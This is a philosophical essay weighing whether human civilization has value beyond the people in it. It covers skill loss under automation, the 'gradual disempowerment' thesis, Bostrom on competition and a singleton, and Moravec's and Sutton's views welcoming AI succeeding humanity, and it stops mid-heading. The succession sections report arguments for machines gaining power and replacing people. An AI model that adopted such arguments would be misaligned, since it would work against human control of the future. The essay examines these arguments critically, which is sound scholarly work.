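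Self-reliance is also a flawed example because people who can feed themselves have usually spent time learning to farm, so their history differs from that of people who never learned. If we prefer their civilization, we may be valuing the farming rather than the safety it provides. A fair test needs a weakness as well hidden as the fungus, and in that case there seems little reason to prefer the robust civilization. Robustness therefore fits poorly in premise 2 as a separate source of final value. A defender could replace it with self-reliance, although a welfarist might reply that self-reliance is just good for the people who have it.

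Robustness still matters as insurance if a civilization has anything worth protecting. The argument then depends on whether being provided for would make human civilization more fragile.

### How a community can lose a craft

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a community can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn it from the best person available. Most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, but a few surpass the expert through luck or experiment. In the model, α measures how far a typical learner falls short, which depends on the craft, and β measures how much learners' results vary.

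Henrich assumes that these results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its average is higher than its most common value by εβ, where ε is about 0.577, so learners fall short of the expert by α − εβ on average. In a group of N people, the best can expect to be ahead of the average by β ln N. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore the expert's lead minus the learners' shortfall:

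Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1, so that learners fall short of the expert by 7.42 on average. In a group of 1,000, the expert leads the average by 6.91, and average skill falls by about 0.5 in a generation. In a group of 2,000, the lead is 7.60 and average skill rises by about 0.2. Average skill stays constant when the group size N equals e^(α/β − ε), which is about 1,670 people.

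| Difficulty of the craft (α/β) | Learners needed to avoid decline |
|---|---|
| 6 | About 230 |
| 8 | About 1,670 |
| 10 | About 12,400 |

A society of 100,000 in which 1 per cent practise a craft of difficulty 8 has only 1,000 learners, so it gradually loses the craft, or at least its finer techniques. Henrich expects people to end up with a simpler version that is easier to copy. In a society of ten million, 1 per cent is 100,000 people, enough to sustain every craft in the table. But if machines do all the surgery in that society and only one person in ten thousand learns it as a hobby, surgery again has only 1,000 learners.

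### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappear.

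Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. One researcher suspects that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Stone tools improved slightly, which fits Henrich's model, because an easy craft can keep improving in a group too small to sustain a hard one. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children, the old and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, and arrived at about 800 learners.

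Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were not worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and had fishing nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn capes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

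Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this reading of the evidence. They accept bone points as the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder. (Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich calls them crude rafts.)

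They also doubt that people copy the most skilled. In small societies, children seem to learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone copies only a parent, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents slows the change without altering the break-even number, but he assumed that people otherwise copy the most skilled. A shrinking group could also make up for lost talent by practising more. The critics found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Six found no effect of population size.

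According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Bentley and O'Brien suggested that Henrich's result might also depend on the Gumbel distribution. Increasing a group from 1,000 to 100,000 people extends the expert's lead by about 3.6 standard deviations under a Gumbel distribution, but by just over one under an ordinary bell curve. Henrich calls a craft complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead defined complexity by how much a thing's components depend on one another, which is closer to the meaning in premise 2, and found that population size mattered much less.

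According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies. Contact with other groups may explain some of these cases. In the simulations of African hunter-gatherers in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, scattered groups could keep complex skills if they exchanged them often enough. The paper plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* is harder to reconcile with the model. Planes flew further over successive generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when participants could learn from two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember. The groups were tiny, so the experiment does not show what happens when the number of practitioners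 grows from a thousand to ten thousand.

Some evidence supports Henrich. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. Mark Collard, who led that study, is also one of the critics from 2016. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence, and the critics replied in the same issue.

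The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the model still helps explain what could happen to a difficult skill that few people practise. A society provided for by machines would be better placed than Tasmania to keep such a skill. Its machines could demonstrate surgery perfectly for ever, so the standard that learners copy would not decline from one generation to the next, and its people would have far more time to practise. But if students can learn surgery only from machines, their society is not fully independent of them. When the machines stop, only the surgeons already trained will remain, and they may be too few to pass on the skill.

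### Experiments on lost skill

Skill can also fade within a working life. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors still did some examinations without the software, and the study compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

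The study compares two periods, so something besides the software may have changed between them. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with the software, so a heavier workload might explain part of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue. In most randomized trials, doctors detected more adenomas when they used such software. Patients may therefore be better off while the software works, even if their doctors become less able to detect adenomas without it.

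People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without help. Another group used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and the harm to exam results largely disappeared.

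Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who rarely flew by hand could handle the controls well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

All these people could presumably regain the skill with practice, and in each study other people still had it and could teach it. The danger to a whole society comes when a skill fades in one generation and the next never learns it.

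### When a society no longer needs its people

A society whose people have lost their skills is in danger if its machines fail. Even if the machines work perfectly, people might lose whatever keeps the society serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed may matter more. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

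A café serves coffee because customers want it and can pay for it, mostly with wages. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. If machines did all the work, wages would no longer connect what people want with what firms make. People might still get income from shares or the state, but firms would no longer need to pay them for anything.

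Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this has given them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. They also need officials and police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run by machines to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from something like oil and so can be less attentive to its citizens.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If machines could spread it among themselves, it might survive no matter how much it harmed people.

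Using one of these systems to correct another can make matters worse. If a government replaces lost wages with a regular payment, people come to rely on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think machines will take it over, so in Henrich's terms the number of learners would start falling before the machines arrived.

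David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, summarized the main idea in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He admitted that people might live in luxury for a long time and that keeping them alive could be cheap. He expects the danger to come later, when growth in the machine economy makes land or energy scarce. Using an acre to support a few people might then look like a selfish waste of resources.

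The mechanism shows why we need to ask *what* is robust. Kulveit and colleagues observe that, in the past, societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they relied on the people they were failing. A government that relied only on machines could neglect its people and survive. The system would be more robust, but the people in it would be less safe. Version 4 could also turn into version 3, with machines in charge, without anyone choosing the change.

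But being needed isn't the only reason people are treated well. Most rich societies support people with severe disabilities and pensioners who will never work again, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norway was already a democracy that taxed its citizens, and the people who vote for pensions expect to grow old themselves. We have no example of a state that kept serving its people for generations without needing any of them. Millidge observes that most individuals already have little influence, but this doesn't remove the worry, because states have still needed people collectively.

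### Whether machines would make a society safer

Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Machines might also spot epidemics sooner, keep grain in reserve and repair a flood defence overnight. Any comparison between hypothetical machine failures and the record of human-run societies should include the famines those societies have often suffered.

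Suppose a society of ten million people runs itself and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a famine that kills 5 per cent of them. Suppose machines provide for another society of the same size, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a breakdown that kills 90 per cent because nobody can farm. Expected deaths are 500 a year in the first society and 90 in the second. Someone who wanted to minimize expected deaths would therefore choose the second, even though a breakdown there would be far worse than a famine in the first.

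Someone who wanted the civilization to last might choose differently. A civilization could recover from a famine that killed 5 per cent of its people, but a breakdown that killed 90 per cent might end it. A human-run society can also destroy itself, though, perhaps in a nuclear war. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 a year and machines removed it, the machine-provided society would be safer by this measure as well. Nobody knows the figures, so the claim that machine provision makes a civilization more fragile is a guess.

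A society might also use machines while keeping the ability to do without them. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 1990s but brought them back in 2015, partly because satellite navigation might fail. This kind of insurance need not take many people. If Henrich's model is right, about 1,670 people can maintain a craft of difficulty 8. Ten million people could therefore maintain nearly 6,000 such crafts if each person practised one, and people with no jobs would have the time.

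But they might not bother. Everyone benefits if somebody can perform surgery by hand, but each person can leave the years of training to others. Hobbies won't necessarily preserve the skills people need, since more people may want to play the violin than maintain sewers. An elected government could pay people to keep up the dull but essential skills, or require everyone to train for a year. In version 2, neither would happen unless the machines arranged it.

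### What civilization's long survival is evidence of

Human civilization has lasted for thousands of years, and some people take this as evidence that it is robust and that we should not hand it over to something untested. They appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer some things have lasted, the longer we should expect them to go on.

Having lasted a long time implies a long expected future only under some patterns of survival. Suppose the chance that a thing lasts beyond age t is proportional to 1/t². Something that has reached age t can then expect to last another t years, so a civilization 5,000 years old could expect another 5,000. If the risk of ending is instead the same every year and we know what it is, age makes no difference to the expected time left. If we don't know the risk, long survival is some evidence that it is low, but weaker evidence than it seems, because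 a civilization that has died out has nobody left to record how long it lasted.

A more serious objection is that civilization did not survive as one structure. The Roman Empire fell, nation states replaced feudal lords, and hereditary monarchs lost their power to parliaments. If we date our present structure from the rise of industrial democracy about two hundred years ago, then by the same rule we should expect it to last another two hundred years, not five thousand. A society run by machines could even be seen as the next stage in this series.

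A defender can answer that civilization lasted because many separate groups of people kept the skills to rebuild it. When Roman rule ended in Gaul, farmers there still knew how to grow wheat, and scholars in Constantinople went on copying Greek books. One society could fail while others survived, and its neighbours could help restore what it had lost. A single system of machines serving the whole world could remove both the separate groups and the skills. The historical record covers only societies whose members farmed, built and taught for themselves, so it offers little guide to how long a society would last after its members stopped doing so.

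## Continued evolution as an end

Over several centuries after Roman rule ended in Gaul, the Latin spoken there turned into French. Under Premise 2, such continued evolution is one of the features that give a civilization final value. But French is no better than Latin, and plenty of changes make things worse. Someone who values change for its own sake has to explain which changes are valuable and why.

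### Four kinds of change

A fishing town could change in several ways over three hundred years. The young men tilt their caps to the left, and later to the right. When the herring move north, the town builds bigger boats. Each generation of pilots adds rocks and currents to the charts it inherited. After a long quarrel, the townspeople forbid captains to flog their crews, because they have come to believe flogging is wrong.

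The caps are an example of mere change, the boats of adaptation to circumstances, the charts of cumulative growth of knowledge, and the ban on flogging of deliberate revision of values. A society can have one of these without the others. If Tasmanians gave up fishing because it wasn't worth the effort, as some archaeologists think, they adapted and lost knowledge in the process.

According to premise 4, human civilization stops evolving when machines provide everything, but machines would affect these kinds of change differently. Fashions in caps could keep changing even in version 2, where people are idle. Machines would do most of the adapting, since they would find the herring. Knowledge might grow faster than ever, though perhaps no human would understand the charts. In version 3, where people are active but machines direct society, the townspeople could argue about flogging, but the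 machines would decide whether to allow it. The townspeople's decision would take effect only in version 4, where people are in charge.

### Hayek on progress

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960), in *The Common Sense of Progress*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, admits that most people never chose progress. It brings them much that they want, but it also takes away things they love. He describes peasants in remote mountain valleys who cherish a way of life that has become a dead end, and says nomads probably complained just as much about enclosed fields. He thinks a majority that could vote on every change involved in progress would probably end up stopping it altogether.

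He still favoured progress. Earlier in the chapter he calls it "movement for movement's sake", because people enjoy their intelligence in learning something new and in the effects of having learned it. By progress he means a process of adaptation and learning that changes what people want as well as what they can do. The changes in what people want are unplanned, because he thinks human reason can neither predict nor deliberately shape its own future.

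Hayek doubts that we can say whether progress makes people happier, because their wants change along the way. He thinks nobody can know whether we would be better off if we had stopped a hundred or a thousand years ago. He adds that the answer doesn't matter, because what matters is that people strive successfully for whatever seems attainable at the time. A welfarist could not dismiss the question so easily, and this is the closest Hayek comes to premise 2. But he is praising people's use of their minds, which happens in individual lives and which an objective list theorist could count as part of well-being.

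Hayek's other reasons are instrumental. He quotes Adam Smith's observation that the labouring poor are happiest while a society is getting richer and find life hard once it has stopped. But Smith was writing about people who live by their work, and in the machine-provided society nobody has to work for a living. Hayek also argued that the rich countries of 1960 could not safely stop advancing, because poorer countries had seen their wealth and might go to war if their own hopes came to nothing. He allowed that people might one day be free again to choose whether to keep advancing so fast. Machines that supplied the whole world could bring that day closer.

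### Dewey on growth

The American philosopher John Dewey trusted deliberate change far more than Hayek did. In lectures published in 1920, he said that growth is the only moral end, meaning that the good lies in improving and never in a finished state. A doctor, for example, aims to make a particular patient healthier, and there is no final state of health at which everyone can stop. By the same standard, Dewey considered a person bad if they were getting worse, however good they had been.

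Dewey wanted people to treat their moral principles as working hypotheses. The townspeople might try a year without flogging, see whether the crews still obeyed, and revise their view of punishment based on the result. So of the four kinds of change, he prized deliberate revision of values most. He also thought that happiness consists in succeeding at something, and he dismissed "a millennium of ease in relief from all struggle and labor" as tedious. If he was right, the idle residents of version 2 are not happy, which gives welfarists a reason to reject their society.

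Dewey's critics asked what people were supposed to grow towards. A burglar can also grow, by getting better at burglary. Dewey replied in 1938 that we have to ask whether such growth helps or hinders growth in general, and a burglar's career probably closes off most other kinds of growth. This test works for the burglar, but less well for a conqueror who burns cities and also learns languages, studies engineering and writes fine prose. We seem to need some other standard to tell good growth from bad.

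Two of Dewey's other views make it awkward to cite him in support of premise 2. First, he judged institutions by how much they contribute to the growth of each of their members, so he cared about the growth of individuals. Individuals could grow even in a civilization that never changed, just as a child can grow by learning geometry that has not changed since Euclid. Second, he rejected any fixed division between final and instrumental value. He thought that calling everyday work merely instrumental had encouraged people to tolerate its drudgery. In his view, whatever a particular situation calls for, such as better health or a better wage, is the final good in that situation.

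### Mill's stagnant pool

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues for experiments in living. He thought few people's experiments would improve on existing practice, but that without those few, life would become "a stagnant pool". He did not value mere change, and he mocks his contemporaries for insisting that everyone dress alike while allowing the fashion to change once or twice a year, as long as everyone changes together.

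Mill also thought that people with original ideas keep old practices alive. If there were nothing new left to do, people might carry on with the old things and forget the reasons for them, "like cattle, not like human beings". Such lifeless customs could not withstand a shock from anything really alive, and Mill thought a civilization made of them could die out, as the Byzantine Empire had. The Byzantine Empire is a poor example, because it lasted nearly a thousand years after the western half of the Roman Empire fell, and the army that finally took Constantinople in 1453 vastly outnumbered its defenders.

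Mill's worry is more convincing about a society that keeps its crafts only as a precaution. Version 4 might pay a few thousand people to learn surgery in case the machines fail. If they never had a patient, they might learn to repeat the movements of an operation without being much use to someone who needed one. But this too is an instrumental reason for originality, because it matters only if people might need the surgery.

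### Room to correct mistakes

Mill says that different experiments in living are useful "while mankind are imperfect". The same reasoning is the main argument against lock-in, a state in which a society's institutions or values can no longer change. If the British Empire had fixed its laws for ever in 1750, it would still have slavery and still hang people for theft. Many people in 1750 thought their laws were roughly right, as many people do now. We have probably also made serious mistakes that we can't yet see, and lock-in would make them permanent.

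Machines could make lock-in easier. If they directed society and nobody could change their goals, people might live for thousands of years under the values of whoever built them.

This is a strong argument, but it gives change only instrumental value. On this argument, a society with no mistakes to correct would have no reason to go on changing. The argument also assumes that change tends to be for the better. Suppose a society scores 60 and can either lock in that score or stay open to change and eventually settle at either 90 or 20. With a 70 per cent chance of reaching 90, the expected score from staying open is 69, so staying open is the better bet. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected score is 55, and locking in 60 looks wiser.

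The sum doesn't account for the fact that a society that stays open can sometimes undo a bad change. Germany restored democracy after the Nazis, though only after losing a war. Lock-in can also be partial. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves Germans free to change nearly everything else.

### Finishing what people have started

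In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) values a narrower kind of change. He wants to explain the feeling that human extinction would be bad partly because it would interrupt humanity's story too soon. He argues that some of humanity's projects have a goal, and that it would be good to reach it or at least get closer. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art has no such goal, so it makes no sense to ask how much of it remains to be done.

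Knutzen therefore separates perpetuation-value from progress-value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is good to keep it going, and a project has progress-value if it is good to bring it nearer completion. Scheffler's view, that we want the things we value to last beyond us, mostly concerns perpetuation. Knutzen observes that this view gives no reason to prefer a culture that changes to one that stays the same. Of the four kinds of change, Knutzen relies mainly on the growth of knowledge.

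Knutzen thinks this growth matters even if it makes nobody better off. He says it would obviously be meaningful for future people to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if their welfare stayed the same. He also considers the objection that scientific progress over the centuries is perhaps pointless if it benefits no one. The objection compares this progress to people passing lights from hand to hand across a continent, forming a beautiful pattern visible only from space. That exercise is pointless because nobody ever sees the pattern and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it.

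Knutzen has some sympathy with the objection but replies that science differs from the lights because scientists pursue something of real value, and because people can take part in the work and care how it turns out. This reply will not convince a welfarist, who denies that understanding nature has value apart from what it does for people. Knutzen leaves open how much weight progress should have, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

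If he is right, welfarism is false, but premise 1 does not follow. Knutzen compares humanity's projects to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has value beyond that of its members. Similarly, completing physics could be valuable even if the civilization that completed it was not valuable for its own sake.

### Whether a finished civilization should still want to change

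Progress-value runs out. Once people had finished all their worthwhile projects, Knutzen's reason for wanting humanity to continue would no longer apply. He accepts this, because there may be other reasons, such as the welfare of future people. (New projects may also join the list as time goes on.)

Suppose a civilization has a complete physics and just laws, and has good reason to believe that it does. Its people still make friends, raise children and perform old plays. They also understand why their laws are just, so Mill's comparison to cattle does not apply to them. Every child would still have to learn physics from the beginning, so Hayek's pleasure in learning and Dewey's growth would remain. It is hard to see what this civilization would gain from changing its laws.

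A more extreme case supports premise 2 better. Two civilizations last for ten thousand years, and their people are equally happy. In one, each century exactly repeats the century before. People compose symphonies without knowing that somebody wrote the same notes a hundred years earlier, and they repeal the same unjust laws their ancestors repealed, because the laws return every century. In the other civilization, the symphonies are new and the laws stay repealed. People learn, create and argue just as much in the repeating civilization, yet many people would think the other one better.

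A welfarist can answer that a life is just as good if someone else has already lived one exactly like it. We may also prefer the second civilization only because its history would make a better book, even though nobody will read that book. I don't find these replies decisive, but the example involves exact repetition, which a civilization can avoid by writing a few new plays each century. The example gives no reason to want change in everything, or change that never slows down.

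A finished civilization also differs from a locked one because it can still change. If someone found a flaw in its laws, people could fix it. Even if no one ever found a flaw, many of us would rather belong to the civilization that could change. A defender of premise 2 might therefore do better to value the *ability* to change than change itself, although a welfarist can say that this ability is valuable only because it is good for the people who have it.

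### Bostrom's objection to trusting evolution

Bostrom uses "Panglossian" for the view that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has so far. The name comes from Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything happens for the best. Bostrom intends his scenarios of mindless outsourcers and joyless workers as warnings against the Panglossian view, and he also makes two arguments against it.

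Our past success may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before intelligent beings evolved, the people on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success. Such a record is therefore poor evidence that success was likely.

The other argument is that a good trend can end. Joking, dancing and falling in love either helped our ancestors survive and reproduce or came along with traits that did. Future conditions may favor something else, such as constant work. Organization could still grow more complex. A civilization might therefore keep two of the features in premise 2, complexity and continued evolution, but lose everything that made it worth having.

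Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and future minds might reproduce by copying themselves. They might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank today asks for statements instead of looking at the customer's watch. Besides, some displays, such as the posturing that leads to gang violence, are not worth keeping.

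### How a small difference in growth adds up

An invented example shows how competition could do this without anyone intending it. Communities that keep time for leisure and art start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The other communities do nothing but produce, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Communities with leisure and art | Pure producers | Share held by communities with leisure |
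|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 717 | 132 | 84.5% |
| 200 | 5,196 | 17,293 | 23.1% |
| 300 | about 37,600 | about 2,274,000 | 1.6% |

For the first century hardly anyone would notice a problem. The producers overtake the other communities after about 159 years.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which the communities with leisure could be outcompeted. In one, the producers gradually take the communities' resources until the communities die out. In the other, the communities survive and may even prosper, but their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The table illustrates this second sense, with the communities 52 times as rich after 200 years as when they began.

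Bostrom thinks that even this milder outcome would be a disaster, because the producers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Whether it would be depends on what the producers do with their wealth. Bostrom acknowledges that if they are unconscious machines that trade with everyone else, the communities with leisure might be better off with a smaller share of a much larger total. He also denies that winning makes the producers more deserving. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

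### Schmookler's tribes

Bostrom writes about the future, but Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, argues that competition of this kind has shaped civilization for ten thousand years. He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, who can have peace only if they all choose it. If even one tribe is bent on conquest, its neighbours may be destroyed or absorbed, or they may flee or build up their own power, and in every case the ways of power spread.

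Schmookler argues that people invent many ways of life, but competition determines which of them last. He contrasts this with the common-sense view that societies evolve as a cuisine does, with people trying new dishes and keeping those they like. A gentle and contented society may disappear because of its neighbours, so its disappearance is not evidence of how good it was to live in. He blames societies' circumstances more than human nature, so he has some hope that people could change them.

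Schmookler's theory explains why armies and taxes are so common, but power and human welfare have often risen together because states needed capable workers and soldiers. Machines could end that need. Treaties and alliances can weaken the pressure he describes. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived without one, although neighboring Nicaragua kept its army.

### A single world authority

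If competition threatened everything we value, Bostrom sees only two ways to respond. One is to prevent dangerous competitors from arising, but this might require a completely static society that banned experiments and reorganization. He says such a "fossilized world seems intrinsically undesirable". This brief remark is the closest his paper comes to premise 2. He also thinks this approach would fail, since some people today would already give up leisure to get ahead.

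He prefers to change what competition rewards. In the example, suppose each group starts with 100 units of wealth. After a year the communities with leisure have 102 and the producers have 105. A tax that moves 1.5 units from the producers to the communities with leisure leaves each group with 103.5. Such a tax, repeated every year, would keep their shares equal, and both groups would grow by 3.5 per cent a year.

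One country could not do this alone. If it grew by 3.5 per cent a year beside an equally rich country of untaxed producers, it would have only about 19 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. He thinks voluntary spending would not be enough, because everyone might want worthwhile ways of life to survive but leave others to pay for them.

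According to Bostrom, a singleton need not forbid novelty, because it could allow new music, new sciences and new kinds of family and step in only if a development turned out badly. But it must also prevent any change that would overthrow its constitution, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate revision of values. Suppose people decided after three centuries that its idea of a worthwhile life was wrong. If they could amend the constitution, competitors might find a way to amend it too, but without a power to amend it, the mistake would be permanent. Bostrom recognizes the danger that an oppressive regime could become global and last forever, and he does not claim that people should start building a singleton now.

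### Hanson on the loss of competing cultures

The economist Robin Hanson has recently argued that the trouble is too little selection between cultures. A few centuries ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced famine, war and disease. Cultures with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Many people led miserable lives, but the process kept cultures adaptive, meaning good at surviving and spreading. Now most of the world is merging into one rich and peaceful culture that changes its values quickly. Firms and fashions within it still compete, but few separate cultures remain for selection to act on.

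Some invented figures show why variety between communities might matter. Suppose each new custom has a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous in the long run. If a thousand villages each adopt a different custom, about fifty choose badly and the rest can carry on. If the whole world adopts the same twenty customs one after another, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is disastrous, which would leave no unaffected neighbours to copy.

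Hanson points to falling birth rates as a sign that shared values have already drifted in a harmful direction. But selection has not stopped completely. A 1953 study found that the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America that opposed birth control, averaged about nine children per woman. If the children of such groups stayed and kept their customs, the groups would make up a growing share of the population.

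Hanson fears that our civilization will decay without selection, but Bostrom draws a different lesson from small families. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and Bostrom warns that this could end if evolution produced people, or copied minds, that wanted as many descendants as possible. He fears that selection will resume and remove what we value.

Hanson and Bostrom also disagree about control. Hanson distrusts world government because every organization so far has decayed, and the only remedy he knows of is competition that replaces decayed organizations with healthier ones. His proposals include letting capitalism run everything and governing small groups by betting markets that forecast how well each policy would help the group survive and spread. Bostrom would object that a group can survive and spread without being worth belonging to, and Hanson's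 account of the miserable peasants supports that objection.

Hanson's third proposal gives people a larger part in choosing their future. A big group would adopt a long-term goal that a declining civilization could not reach, such as having a million people live in space, and use betting markets to choose policies that would help achieve it. People could use the markets to judge which policies were likely to work, but they would still have to decide whether the goal was worth pursuing.

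## Whether the civilization must be human

Hanson's suggested goal of having a million people live in space leaves open why they should be people rather than machines. Machines don't need air or food, and a civilization of them might be more complex than ours, harder to wipe out and quicker to change. That possibility makes it harder to defend premise 3, that a successor civilization would not fully make up for the loss of the human one.

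According to Premise 2, a civilization's final value comes partly from its complexity, robustness and continued evolution, whoever carries them on. If human civilization scores 20 for these features and a machine civilization would score 60, replacing the human civilization with the machine one is a gain of 40. Premises 1 and 2 were meant to count against a society in which machines provide everything, but on these figures they are a reason to replace people altogether. A welfarist would still care what happened to the people, but might not object much if nobody died early, each generation had fewer children, and the machines had good lives.

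### Machines as descendants

The American roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to something like this. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that robots would surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years. Humanity would then have "produced a worthy successor" or, seen another way, would have turned itself into something new. He expected people on Earth to enjoy a long retirement. Governments would tax automated companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. People would vote and machines would not, so this is close to version 4 of the machine-provided society, where people are active and in charge.

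In Moravec's scenario, the successors would live in space. Anyone who wanted to exceed the legal limits on human enhancement would have to give up their vote, pension and home on Earth in return for enough money to settle there. They would join automated companies that had lost their parent firms and were free to rewrite the laws built into them. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". He expects each generation of Exes to be more complex than the last and to live in more habitats, until their diversity is "astronomically greater" than that of life on Earth. Someone who valued complexity and continued evolution wherever they occurred would have to prefer Moravec's world to ours in those respects.

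It is less clear what else the Exes would have. Neighbours would probably eat any entity that failed to keep up. Each Ex would also keep a constitution of basic principles that it deliberately did not question, and these constitutions would change mainly because Exes with bad ones died out. Bostrom's warning against trusting evolution applies to such a world. Moravec answers that former humans would have no reason to become psychopaths, and that a good reputation would be valuable among immortals who could remember billions of others. His answer gives a reason to expect honest dealing, but it doesn't give one to expect music or friendship.

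In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that such machines would bring about our demise. Moravec replied that "the robots will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation. But children continue humanity because they are human. The comparison is reassuring only if robots can continue humanity in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

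### Sutton on succession

The Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

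These steps lead at most to a prediction, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming what he predicts. One is that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science. He also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages, beginning with stars, planets and life. People and animals replicate, which means they can produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. In the stage now beginning, designers who do understand intelligence can change it as they like. If he is right, machines would be far better than people at deliberate revision, which is one kind of continued evolution.

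Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence on the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that we shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because we were here first.

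According to NUS News, Sutton has called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" for the world. He was more cautious with Patel, acknowledging that succession could turn out badly and saying that change should be voluntary. If succession requires people's consent, they could refuse it, so it isn't inevitable.

### Hanson on descendants unlike us

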